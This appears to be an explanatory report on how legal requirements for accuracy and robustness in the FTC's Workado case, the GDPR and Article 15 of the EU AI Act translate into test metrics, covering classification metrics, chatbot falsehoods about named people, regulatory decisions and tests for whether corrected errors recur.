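# Turning legal requirements for accuracy and robustness into measurable properties of AI systems

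## From a legal word to a test result

Several bodies of law require AI systems, or the personal data that organisations process, to be "accurate", and some also require systems to be "robust". Hardly any of them give a number. Anyone testing a system against such a law, or judging someone else's test, must first work out what the law treats as an error, because a high score proves little if the test measured something other than what the law protects. They must then decide how to count errors, which test cases to use, and how many errors are too many.

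Workado, a company in Arizona, sold a tool called AI Content Detector, which labels text as human-written or machine-written, and marketed it mainly to marketers, students and other writers. It advertised the tool as 98.3% accurate. *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025), a complaint by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, traces that figure to the work of students in Norway, who had built the model inside the tool for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic prose and then released it for anyone to use. According to the complaint, they trained the model on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and it did very well on abstracts. They also tested it on non-academic text and posted the results. Its best score there was 74.5%, and it correctly identified only 53.2% of the machine-written texts.

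The complaint objects to Workado using the result of its test on abstracts to describe a different task, and does not challenge the test itself. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids deceptive business practices, and the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) alleges that the model could not reach 98 percent "for its intended purpose", a phrase that a European lawyer would recognise. Workado settled, so the allegations remain unproven. The final order, which the FTC's commissioners approved 3–0, bars the company from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. "Intended purpose" means the use, context and users for which the provider says the system is made, and most legal duties on performance are measured against it.

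### Four ways to count the same errors

A detector of this kind sorts texts into two classes, with "machine-written" as the positive class and "human-written" as the negative one. Each output is then a true positive (machine-written text, flagged), a false positive (human-written text, flagged), a true negative (human-written text, not flagged) or a false negative (machine-written text, not flagged).

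The two students, Nicolai Thorer Sivesind and Andreas Bentzen Winje, published their scores as rates on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, under the title *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models* (2023). If half of the 3,000 test abstracts were machine-written, the following counts fit the rates for the model that Workado used.

| | Flagged as machine-written | Passed as human-written | Total |
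|---|---|---|---|
| Really machine-written | 1,495 (true positives, TP) | 5 (false negatives, FN) | 1,500 |
| Really human-written | 49 (false positives, FP) | 1,451 (true negatives, TN) | 1,500 |
| Total | 1,544 | 1,456 | 3,000 |

Four basic metrics come straight out of this table.

| Metric | What it is | Formula | Value here | Usual name in machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion correct | Share of all outputs that are right | (TP + TN) / all | 2,946 / 3,000 = 98.2% | Accuracy |
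| Sensitivity | Share of real positive cases that the system finds | TP / (TP + FN) | 1,495 / 1,500 = 99.7% | Recall |
| Specificity | Share of real negative cases that the system correctly leaves alone | TN / (TN + FP) | 1,451 / 1,500 = 96.7% | Specificity |
| Positive predictive value | Share of positive outputs that are right | TP / (TP + FP) | 1,495 / 1,544 = 96.8% | Precision |

On abstracts all four are high and it hardly matters which one a seller quotes. On non-academic text it matters a good deal. Suppose again that half the texts were machine-written, and that the 74.5% and the 53.2% come from the same test. Specificity must then have been about 96%, since 74.5 lies midway between 53.2 and 95.8. So the detector seldom accused a human writer, but it let nearly half of the machine-written text through. A student who fears a false accusation of cheating could live with that. A marketer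 who wants to know whether AI-written copy will be caught could not, and it is the marketer's case that the FTC has in mind when it calls the tool "barely better than a coin toss". (A coin would also flag half of the human texts, so the comparison holds for sensitivity only.)

Positive predictive value also depends on the share of machine-written texts, because it uses both rows of the table of counts. Sensitivity and specificity each use a single row, so a change in that share does not by itself alter them. Suppose a university runs 30,000 abstracts through the detector, and 1,500 of them (5%) are machine-written. At the same sensitivity and specificity, the detector finds 1,495 of those and wrongly flags 931 of the 28,500 human-written ones. Positive predictive value drops from 97% to 62%, so more than a third of the flagged abstracts are human-written, even though the proportion correct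 is still 96.9%.

Developers often combine such figures into one. The F1-score is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, or 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), and is 98.2% here. Many classifiers give each case a score and count it as positive if the score is above a cut-off. Moving the cut-off trades one kind of error for the other. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), another common summary, covers all cut-offs at once. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. These summaries are useful for comparing models. Their drawback for legal purposes, as *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) points out in its study of the EU AI Act, is that a combined score hides which kind of error the system makes, and with it the judgement about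 which kind is worse.

### What benchmarks are for

The test on abstracts is a small example of a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces the modern form to DARPA, the US defence research agency. In the late 1980s, DARPA turned away from grand claims about artificial intelligence and, wanting a sound basis for deciding what to fund, adopted what became known as the Common Task Framework. Under it, researchers work on one concrete prediction problem, with one dataset split into training and evaluation parts, one metric, and a public leaderboard. Researchers have since made this format their main way of judging models, and they now accept a new method largely because it beats the best earlier score.

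The main purpose of a benchmark is still to rank models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, adopts a definition of a benchmark as "a shared framework for comparing AI models". Sivesind and Winje's results fit this definition well. They fine-tuned four base models on the abstracts, listed them side by side and starred the best figure in each column. Bloomz-3b had the highest proportion correct, 98.4%, just ahead of the model that Workado took. These results are good evidence of which base model makes the better detector of machine-written abstracts.

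A legal duty on performance requires asking whether a particular system is good enough for a particular use. Benchmark rank doesn't settle this, since the top model may be too poor for the job and a lower-ranked one may be adequate. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues distinguish "learner-centric" evaluation, which compares models with one another, from "application-centric" evaluation, which assesses a system for a given use. They argue that the AI Act implicitly calls for the second, while the machine learning literature mostly supplies the first. That seems right, but a benchmark can still support a legal claim if its cases and scoring resemble the intended use closely enough. Someone has to show, for each use, that the test measures the property people take it to measure, which researchers call construct validity.

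### The laws, and who judges conformity

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires organisations to keep the personal data they process accurate. *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (Per Meyerdierks and Marek Steffen Jansen, 2026) gives the example of a complaint, now before Ireland's regulator, that ChatGPT invented a story in which a named Norwegian man had murdered two of his children. Article 15 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. High-risk systems are those in sensitive uses or products for which the Act sets binding requirements. EU medical device law, chiefly Regulations 2017/745 and 2017/746, requires manufacturers to show that a device or diagnostic test, including software, is safe and performs as they intend. The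 standards bodies, ISO and IEC worldwide and CEN and CENELEC in Europe, write the technical documents that define terms and test methods.

The AI Act and the medical device regulations are product safety laws whose shared design goes back to a Council resolution of 7 May 1985. CEN's *The 'New Approach'* states the design's first principle, that legislation is limited to "essential" requirements. In practice, these requirements state a result to achieve or a risk to deal with and leave the technical solution open, so that the law does not go out of date with each new technology. This is also why Article 15 of the AI Act uses the word "appropriate" and gives no percentage.

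The detail comes from harmonised standards. The European Commission requests a standard, CEN and CENELEC draft it, and the Commission assesses the result and cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. From then on, a company that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities start by assuming its product meets the legal requirement. Article 40 of the AI Act limits this presumption to the requirements that the standard covers. Following a standard is voluntary, and a company may show that it complies by other means, but it then has to do so without the presumption.

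The Commission's Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service, expects a standard on accuracy to guide providers in choosing metrics and thresholds and in measuring reliably. But it acknowledges in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024) that standards may be unable to prescribe metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues are more sceptical and expect standards to provide mainly procedures, because standard-setters tend to avoid hard questions of value and experts disagree on acceptable error rates. On either view, providers will often have to choose and defend the thresholds themselves. The standards for the AI Act are also late, and the EU's legislators gave the delay as one reason for amending the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the "Digital Omnibus on AI".

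Conformity assessment determines whether a product meets the requirements. For most high-risk systems under the AI Act, the provider, which is the company that develops the system and places it on the market, does this assessment itself and keeps technical documentation to support the result. Other cases involve a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state. Article 43 lets providers of biometric systems choose between the two routes if they have applied harmonised standards. An AI system in a product that already has its own safety law, such as a medical device, goes through that law's procedure, which then also covers the AI Act's requirements. Some product laws let a manufacturer that has applied harmonised standards do without an outside assessor. Under the European Union's 2026 amendment, the manufacturer can use this option only if it has also applied harmonised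 standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A gap in the AI standards can therefore make an outside assessor necessary where the product law alone would not require one.

National market surveillance authorities can check the product after it goes on sale. Under the GDPR, which is not a product law, data protection authorities instead supervise the organisations handling the data.

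### "Accuracy" and "precision"

The Workado papers show how easily accuracy can be confused with sensitivity. The company's 98.3% was the proportion of texts classified correctly. In announcing the settlement, the FTC compared it with an "accuracy rate" of 53 percent on general-purpose content, but that figure is the model's sensitivity, the share of machine-written texts it caught. The comparable figure was 74.5%. Either number contradicts the advertised claim, so the confusion did no harm here, but it could decide the outcome of a closer case.

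"Accuracy" has at least three more meanings in law and measurement. Under the GDPR, it concerns whether data about a person are correct. In the AI Act, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain, it is an umbrella term for how well a system does the task its provider designed it for. The Commission, in its request for standards, warns against confusing this meaning with "statistical accuracy". In measurement science, accuracy combines trueness, which is how close the average of repeated measurements comes to the reference value, and measurement precision, which is how closely the repeats agree with each other. Bathroom scales that read three kilos too high every morning have good precision but poor trueness. In machine learning, "precision" has an unrelated meaning, positive predictive value.

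From here on, "accuracy" on its own refers only to the legal term. "Proportion correct" means the share of all outputs that are correct, and "positive predictive value" means the share of positive outputs that are correct. "Precision" refers only to measurement.

### The steps from law to evidence

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices in any evaluation of performance: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and what level to accept. They call these choices "techno-normative" because each is a technical decision that also decides how much each party's risk counts. The results are still not arbitrary, because once someone has recorded the choices, another tester can repeat the measurement and check the result. The sequence below starts with a legal question, moves through these choices, and ends with a duty to keep monitoring.

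1. Find which law applies and what it counts as an error. One system can fall under several laws. If a hospital's diagnostic software also writes patient notes, a false sentence about one patient raises a question under the GDPR, while a tendency to miss disease is a matter for medical device law and the AI Act. For Workado the error lay in the distance between an advertisement and the evidence behind it.

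2. Choose metrics and test data that match that error. A skin cancer detector that never reports melanoma can still have a very high proportion correct, because melanoma is rare. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in compliance with the AI Act, lists unsuitable metrics among its types of failure and gives the example of applying root-mean-square error, a measure for numerical predictions, to a system that generates content.

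3. Fix an acceptance threshold, the score that the system must reach, before running the test. This is separate from the cut-off inside a classifier. *ComplianceAtlas* treats "better than baseline" as a gap, since a system can beat a poor predecessor and still be poor. It also faults thresholds that cover only the model, when what reaches the user is a whole system.

4. Test under changed conditions. Robustness is how well performance holds up when inputs or circumstances differ from those of the main test. Workado advertised detection of text from Bard, Claude and GPT-4, although the developers had trained the model only on ChatGPT's output, and the FTC alleged that the company never tested for the difference. Purely offline testing is another gap in *ComplianceAtlas*, which confines it to systems that classify, predict or rank. The restriction is hard to justify, because a text generator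 also meets users whose requests look nothing like the test set.

5. Document the choices and monitor the system in use. A provider may have a rigorous laboratory test and still lack any dashboard, alert or automatic comparison to catch a decline after release; *ComplianceAtlas* ties that gap to the AI Act's rules on risk management and on monitoring after sale. Deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system under their own authority, have to monitor it too. The records matter as much as the scores, because an assessor who arrives later has little else to go on. Workado's settlement with the FTC obliges the company to retain the evidence for any claim it makes about how well its detectors work.

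## What counts as an error under data protection law

The GDPR protects individuals, so an error under it is a false or outdated piece of data about a particular person. Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. It also requires "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify, without delay, data that are inaccurate "having regard to the purposes for which they are processed". Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected without undue delay and incomplete data completed. The controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process the data, is responsible for meeting the requirements of both articles.

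The term "personal data" potentially covers "all kinds of information, not only objective but also subjective", according to the EU Court of Justice (CJEU), as quoted in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025). The information only has to relate to an identifiable person. A sentence that a chatbot makes up about a named woman in Lyon is therefore personal data about her, even though nobody entered it in a database.

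The first half of Article 5(1)(d), "accurate", reads as an absolute requirement, while the second half, "every reasonable step", is a duty of effort. On a sensible reading, one false answer from a chatbot does not by itself prove a breach, but a controller that knows the answer is false and leaves it uncorrected has little defence. A test therefore has to cover both how often the system is wrong and what happens after someone complains.

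### Accuracy depends on the purpose

Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked to see his script. In *Nowak* (C-434/16, 2017), a case under the directive that preceded the GDPR, the CJEU held that the script was his personal data, but that the right to rectify inaccurate data did not let a candidate correct wrong answers. An examining body keeps a script as a record of what the candidate knew on the day, and wrong answers are part of that record. The script would be inaccurate if the examiners had mixed up two candidates' papers or lost some of the sheets, or if the written comments misstated what the examiner thought.

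The same reasoning applies to AI systems. A log that stores a chatbot's outputs word for word is accurate even if the outputs are false. When one of those outputs is shown to a user who asked who somebody is, it needs a different test because it serves a different purpose.

The CJEU applied this approach to the GDPR in *Deldits* (2025). VP, an Iranian national, obtained refugee status in Hungary in 2014 by relying on their transgender identity. According to the Court's press release, *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025), medical certificates described VP as born female with a male gender identity, yet the asylum register listed VP as female. The authority refused to correct the entry because VP had not proved that they had undergone surgery. The Court recalled that accuracy depends on the purpose of the processing, as the legal publisher Lexxion notes. If the register holds gender data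 to identify people, the relevant fact is the gender a person lives in, not the one assigned at birth. The Court also held that an authority may ask for relevant and sufficient evidence that an entry is wrong but may not demand proof of surgery, according to Inside Privacy's *CJEU Rules on Right of Rectification of Gender Identity*.

A single field can thus have two defensible "true" values. In a later case before the Kúria, Hungary's supreme court, the claimant relied on this to argue that the personal data and address register should show her as female. According to EU Law Analysis (2026), she argued that the register records "sex" and not "sex at birth". Anyone who labels a test set for such a field has to decide what the field records before scoring any outputs, and should document that decision.

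### The UK regulator's "statistical accuracy"

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, with the same accuracy principle. In *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?*, the UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), distinguishes that principle from "statistical accuracy", the proportion correct that engineers report. The ICO links statistical accuracy to a different duty, fairness, because a system that is wrong too often can treat people unfairly. *ICO's third consultation on generative AI*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird, reports that the ICO thinks data need not be 100% statistically accurate, and that how up to date they must be depends on the purpose.

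The distinction matters most for inferences and predictions. Stevens & Bolton's *ICO issues updated guidance on AI and data protection* confirms that these are personal data if they relate to an identifiable person. But the ICO does not treat a prediction as false merely because events turn out otherwise. It advises organisations to record an inference as a statistically informed guess, along with where it came from.

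If a lender's model gives an applicant a 20% chance of missing a payment and the applicant pays every instalment on time, a record reading "20% risk, estimated by the scoring model in March" is still accurate. The record would be inaccurate if the model had used another person's income, or if a clerk had shortened the entry to "defaulter". A separate test, of the model's statistical quality, is whether about a fifth of all the people with a 20% score miss a payment, which can't be determined from one person's record.

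A lender could easily use the label "guess" as an excuse, even though it treats its guesses as good enough to act on when it refuses everyone above 15%. The ICO's 2024 consultation on generative AI partly answers this objection by tying accuracy to how a model is used. According to Fox Rothschild's summary, *The United Kingdom's Information Commissioner's Office has issued guidance on the accuracy* (2024), accuracy should be more central to design and testing the more an organisation uses a model to make decisions about people, or the more users rely on it for information rather than inspiration. The ICO's example is a model that summarises customer complaints, which needs both kinds of accuracy. The summary has to reflect the documents well, and its information about the customer has to be correct. If a call-centre worker recorded the wrong address, a faithful summary will repeat the mistake,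 while a summary can get every personal detail right and still leave out what the customer was complaining about.

### Chatbots and the purpose argument

Errors are harder to define for a general chatbot than for a complaints tool, because the chatbot's purpose is open to argument. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, set up a taskforce on ChatGPT in April 2023 and published its report in May 2024. William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB* calls the report the board's first official document on the relationship between the GDPR and AI. The taskforce accepted that OpenAI processes data to train its model, not necessarily to provide accurate information, and that a probabilistic system can produce biased or made-up text.

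The taskforce also pointed out that users are likely to take a chatbot's outputs as fact, whatever their accuracy. Without this point, the accuracy principle would hardly apply to chatbots, since almost any output would suit the purpose of a system that wasn't designed to produce true statements. The taskforce told providers to warn users clearly, but it also found, as Reuters reported, that such transparency measures are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle". It did not say what would be sufficient. It presented its findings as a common denominator among authorities whose investigations were still running.

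Two complaints by noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, test the point. The first, filed with the Austrian authority in April 2024, concerns a wrong date of birth that ChatGPT gave for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and could not block it without also blocking other information about the complainant. The second, from March 2025, concerns the Norwegian murder story from the previous section. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) recounts that the man had only asked ChatGPT what it knew about him. According to the complaint, the answer mixed the invented crimes with true details, including his home town and the number and sex of his children, so that a reader who knew him would have recognised him. Neither complaint has a known ruling on the merits.

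### The Italian fine that was not about accuracy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, came closest to deciding the question. It temporarily restricted ChatGPT in March 2023, partly because the outputs did not always match the facts, and later fined OpenAI €15 million. The fine was not for inaccurate output. Chiara (2025), in *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*, mistakenly includes Article 5(1)(d), the accuracy principle, in an opening list of violations, but his later discussion of the accuracy charge is correct.

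The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision itself, leaves no doubt. The Garante's staff did charge OpenAI with breaching the accuracy principle, on the ground that ChatGPT was producing inaccurate outputs on 30 March 2023. The Garante then declined to rule on the charge. It regarded the problem as far from solved and OpenAI's remedies as work in progress, so it classed the alleged breach as a continuing one. That made it Ireland's business. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority of the country where a company has its main EU establishment takes the lead on cross-border cases, and OpenAI's Irish establishment had counted as such since 15 February 2024. The Garante sent the accuracy file to Dublin and fined OpenAI for other things:

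| Ground of the fine | Amount |
|---|---|
| Legal basis for training, transparency and age checks, taken together | €9,000,000 |
| Failure to notify the Garante of a data breach | €320,000 |
| Failure to run an information campaign as ordered | €5,680,000 |

On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision. The judge held that the one-stop shop covered finished breaches as well as continuing ones, so the Garante had lost its competence before it issued the fine. She did not examine OpenAI's other nine grounds of appeal. *Establish, Then Escape?*, an analysis on the European Law Blog, doubts that Ireland can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. If it cannot, no authority can. This problem should affect the accuracy charge less than the others, because the Garante treated the inaccuracy as ongoing when OpenAI gained its Irish establishment.

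OpenAI's arguments in the Italian proceedings included a study from November 2023 in which its models had the lowest hallucination rate among the main generative AI services. A hallucination rate measures how often a model produces false statements, and its denominator varies from test to test. Whichever denominator the study used, a ranking of providers doesn't answer a complaint about individuals, because even a provider that ranks first in every such study can have a chatbot that falsely tells a man's neighbours he killed his sons.

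### Whether the model itself contains personal data

The data protection authorities of Hamburg and Denmark hold that a large language model does not contain personal data. They argue that training turns text into abstract mathematical representations and probability weights. The Danish authority compares a model to a statistical report, which is not personal data if it contains only aggregated results. The Hamburg authority accepts that people have rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not over the model itself.

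Nolte and colleagues, by contrast, argue that the format of information is irrelevant under the GDPR. A photograph stored as a JPEG is personal data, even though nobody can recognise a face in the file's raw bytes. They cite estimates that language models memorise between 0.1 and 10 percent of their training data word for word. In their view, if someone can extract a person's data from a model with reasonable effort, the model contains those data, and the rights to access, rectification and erasure apply to the model itself.

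The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 takes a position between the two. It says that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that authorities should judge case by case how likely it is that someone could extract the data. Nolte and colleagues read this as implying that most models are personal data, but a case-by-case test doesn't support so strong a claim.

The argument from memorisation also fits some errors better than others. A wrong birth date that a model picked up from a website is a memorised falsehood, and is in a real sense stored in the model. The invented murders in the Norwegian case were presumably not in any training text. The model generated them in response to a question, so it is not obvious what could be extracted or erased.

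The dispute over whether a model's weights are personal data matters less for testing than for deciding the remedy and who owes it. Testers observe the model's output, which is personal data on either view. But if the weights are personal data too, every company that downloads a copy also holds the false data, and a fix in the original developer's chatbot does not correct those copies.

The GDPR's definition of personal data may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing it, so that whether information counts as personal data would depend on whether the organisation holding it can reasonably identify the person. The proposal leaves the accuracy principle unchanged and is separate from the AI Act amendments that became law in July 2026. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion on it in February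 2026. A narrower definition could help a developer who argues that model weights are not personal data in its hands, but it would make little difference to an answer that gives someone's full name.

### Disclaimers and filters

OpenAI told the Garante that since the launch it had used notices, articles and a pop-up window to warn users not to treat ChatGPT as an accurate source. It added that making a language model 100% accurate is technically impossible. This position is defensible because accuracy depends on purpose. A tool that openly writes fiction, for example, does not process inaccurate data when it invents a scene.

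For a general assistant, the argument is weak. Article 5(1)(d) calls for erasing or rectifying inaccurate data, and a warning does neither. The warning also goes to the user rather than to the person harmed. Finally, Li and colleagues observe that OpenAI frequently highlights accuracy when it announces new models. A company that advertises its product as more factual can hardly maintain that the product isn't meant to provide facts.

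Output filters, which stop a system from showing certain statements, are easier to defend because a working filter keeps the false statement from reaching anyone. The Garante left room for something similar in its April 2023 order, which required OpenAI to offer people a correction or, where that was technically impossible, erasure. OpenAI has relied on this alternative. Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* quotes the taskforce as saying that the company suggests users "shift from rectification to erasure" when correction is not feasible.

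The objection to filtering is that Article 16 gives people a right to correction. A politician whose birth date is wrong wants the right one to appear, and blocking output about her does not achieve that. A filter keyed to a name will also suppress true statements and block statements about other people with the same name, while missing a question that identifies the person by job and town. Under Hamburg's view of models, an effective filter could fully satisfy a request for erasure, but under the view of Nolte and colleagues, it only hides data that the controller still holds.

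Regulators' guidance tends towards reducing errors at the source. The Swedish authority's 2025 report, as Li and colleagues describe it, recommends human review, confidence thresholds and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents before it answers. They also quote guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor that metrics on statistical accuracy "can offer an indicator" of the accuracy of the data a model uses and of its expected performance. "Indicator" seems the right word. (Li and colleagues themselves think that regulators rely on accuracy too much, an argument for a later section.)

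### From the duty to measurements

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers about each of 10,000 people, and 99.5% of the one million answers are correct. The 5,000 false answers could include one about each of 5,000 people, or all 100 answers about each of 50 people. The accuracy score would be the same in both cases.

| | False answers scattered at random | False answers concentrated on a few people |
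|---|---|---|
| Proportion correct | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| False answers | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| People with at least one false answer | about 3,940 | 50 |
| False answers about the worst-affected person | about 5 in 100 | 100 in 100 |

The chance that all 100 answers about a person are correct is 0.995 to the power of 100, or about 61%. The other 39% of people have at least one false answer, which gives the figure of 3,940. Real systems probably lie between the two columns, because some causes of error, such as a namesake with a criminal record or a wrong date on a much-copied web page, affect a particular person and recur whenever anyone asks about them.

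Suppose the next version reaches 99.9% accuracy, reducing the number of false answers to 1,000. In the concentrated case, the errors could disappear for 40 people while every answer for the other ten remains as false as before. Each of those ten has the same right to rectification as they had under the old version, and the improved average does not satisfy it. Three other measurements are closer to what the duty requires.

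To measure **false statements per named person**, the tester lists people, asks the same questions about each one several times, and checks the answers against a reference with a fixed date and purpose. The list needs to include private individuals and people with common names as well as celebrities, because models have far more information about celebrities. Volunteers are the simplest choice because the test itself processes personal data. The tester should report the share of people with at least one false statement and the number of false statements about the worst-affected person. Both figures should separate serious falsehoods, such as an invented murder conviction, from trivial ones, such as a wrong middle name. The tester should also count separately the cases where the model declines to answer. A later section covers how to divide a text into statements and score them.

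**Time to correction** should run from when the controller receives the request until the false statement no longer appears in repeated tests, which may be long after the company has closed the ticket. Article 12 of the GDPR gives a controller one month to tell the person what it has done, with up to two more months for complex or numerous requests. A provider that reports a median time should also report how many requests remain open and for how long, because leaving them out makes corrections look faster than they are.

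**Recurrence after correction.** Nolte and colleagues show on a small scale why it is necessary to test whether a corrected error recurs. They used an editing technique called MEMIT to change a fact stored in GPT-J 6B, an open model that completed "The last name of the president of the USA is" with "Trump". The edited model gave the new answer to the test prompts, and its answer to an unrelated prompt correctly stayed the same. But a related prompt still produced the old answer. The demonstration covers one old, small model and a handful of prompts, so it can't be used to estimate a rate for current systems, but its design is a good one for a test.

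After a correction, the tester asks the original question in many different wordings, along with indirect questions, such as who in a certain town has a conviction for murder. Other questions, about the person's true details and about namesakes, check whether the correction has made other answers wrong. The recurrence rate is the share of the reworded and indirect questions that bring the false statement back. If 6 out of 300 do, the rate is 2%, and if users ask 1,000 similar questions about the person a year, the false statement would appear about 20 times. If there are no recurrences in 300 independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

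The tester should repeat these tests in other languages and with web search switched off, because search results can hide a falsehood that the model would still produce without them. A correction may also fail when the provider replaces the model, so the tester should keep the questions from every upheld complaint and run them again before each release.

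## What the AI Act's accuracy and robustness article requires

Article 15 of the AI Act applies to a system as a whole, whereas under the GDPR one false statement about one person can be an error that somebody must correct, however well the system performs on average. For example, Article 15 covers a tool that sorts job applications into "invite" and "reject", because recruitment is one of the areas in which the Act treats AI as high-risk. If the tool rejects one good candidate by mistake, that does not by itself mean its provider has broken Article 15. The provider has to build a tool that makes few enough such mistakes, still makes few of them after release, and copes with unusual or dishonest applications.

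The European Commission publishes the article's five paragraphs online, with a summary that has no legal force. Much of what a tester needs is in other provisions, especially Articles 3, 8, 9 and 13 and Annex IV.

### When the duties start

No provider has to comply with Article 15 yet. Its requirements were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union postponed them in its July amendment. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses (Annex III), such as the recruitment tool, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by their own safety laws (Annex I), such as medical devices.

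Some systems will be exempt for longer. A provider that lawfully put at least one unit of a type and model on the market before the relevant date may keep selling that type without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Many providers retrain their software every few weeks, and the recital that explains the exemption leaves open whether retraining counts as a significant change.

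Product makers also do not yet know how fully Articles 9 to 15 will apply to them. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law protects people at least as well as the AI Act does, and where it does, those articles may apply only in part. Machinery is already handled separately, and the Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law.

### An "appropriate level"

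Paragraph 1 requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems that reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Three other provisions narrow what is appropriate.

Article 3(18) of the AI Act defines performance as "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 74*, an annotated copy of the recital behind Article 15, includes the Act's definition of intended purpose, which covers the uses a provider describes in its promotional and sales materials, as well as those in its instructions and technical documentation. Marketing can therefore widen the range of uses that a test needs to cover. If the sales page for a recruitment tool offers screening "for any role in any industry", a test on applications for office jobs covers only part of the intended purpose.

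Article 8(1) adds the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which the Act doesn't define. The European Commission's instructions to the standards bodies, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), describe it as a stage of technical capability that rests on consolidated findings and that practitioners accept as good practice. It does not necessarily include the latest research. A provider can thus meet the state of the art without the top score on a public leaderboard, but it would struggle to defend a method that the rest of its industry has abandoned.

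The third element is Article 9, on risk management. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) points out that this article does not require providers to remove every risk. Under Article 9(5), the risk that remains after all measures must be acceptable, and under Article 9(4), providers may balance the Act's requirements against one another. Because Article 9 describes risk management as a continuous process, the paper concludes that providers must regularly set the appropriate level again.

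A system can satisfy one of these elements and fail another. If the best recruitment tools on the market all miss a third of the qualified candidates who have had a career break, a new tool that does the same matches the state of the art, but the harm to those candidates may still be unacceptable. Article 8 only requires providers to take the state of the art into account, whereas Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, so the better reading is that the tool fails if the harm is unacceptable. The opposite case is harder to decide. A tool whose remaining risk is acceptable but which performs clearly worse than its competitors probably needs a good reason for the gap, such as a much simpler design that people can check.

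### Accuracy as the ability to do the job

The Act does not define accuracy either. In the standardisation request, the European Commission describes it as a system's capability "to perform the task for which it has been designed". The proportion of correct outputs, or "statistical accuracy", is only one possible metric for this capability.

This clarification addresses an objection from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, which argued in early 2022 that the draft Act relied on the wrong kind of metric. When the Commission's definition appeared in the first version of the request, in May 2023, Shrishak (2023) welcomed it in *ICCL recommendations in European Commission’s AI standardisation request* but still found the word "accuracy" misleading.

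Davenport's slides, *Natural Language Processing, Standardisation, and the EU AI Act*, give a numerical example of the problem with the detector that never reports cancer. In the example, 1% of people have the cancer. Test A always reports "no cancer". Test B reports "possible cancer" for everyone who has it and for 2% of those who do not. The results for 10,000 people are as follows.

| | Test A | Test B |
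|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, out of 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Healthy people wrongly flagged, out of 9,900 | 0 | 198 |
| Proportion correct | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| Sensitivity | 0% | 100% |
| Positive predictive value | none (no positive outputs) | 34% |

Test A has a higher proportion of correct results than Test B, but it has no meaningful accuracy under the Commission's definition because it cannot do the task at all. Whether Test B is accurate enough depends on how it is used. Two out of three people it flags are healthy, which may be acceptable for a first screening but would be unacceptable as the sole ground for surgery.

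The Commission's phrase "the task for which it has been designed" does not quite match the intended purpose, which includes uses promised in marketing. Workado's detector did well at the task its developers had designed it for, but not at the one Workado advertised. It would therefore do well under the Commission's definition, read literally, but not under the Act's definition of performance. The Act should prevail, because the request forbids standards to define a term in a way that contradicts the Act's aims. A tester should therefore draw the test cases from the advertised use and treat the design brief as background.

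The request also requires the standards to make providers select metrics, declare them, measure them reliably and validate that they work, taking into account the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The standards themselves will set metrics for particular kinds of system only "where justified".

### Consistent performance over the lifecycle

High-risk systems must also "perform consistently" throughout their lifecycle. The Act defines neither "consistently" nor "lifecycle". As Nolte and colleagues note, it elsewhere uses "lifetime", which might mean only the years in operation, while "lifecycle" might run from the first design to the day the provider retires the system. The difference matters little for setting a pass mark, because Article 2(8) exempts systems from the requirements during development, except when a provider tests them in real-world conditions. In practice, the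 duty to perform consistently therefore starts when the system reaches the market. The drafters may have used "lifecycle" just to remind providers to plan for Article 15 from the design stage.

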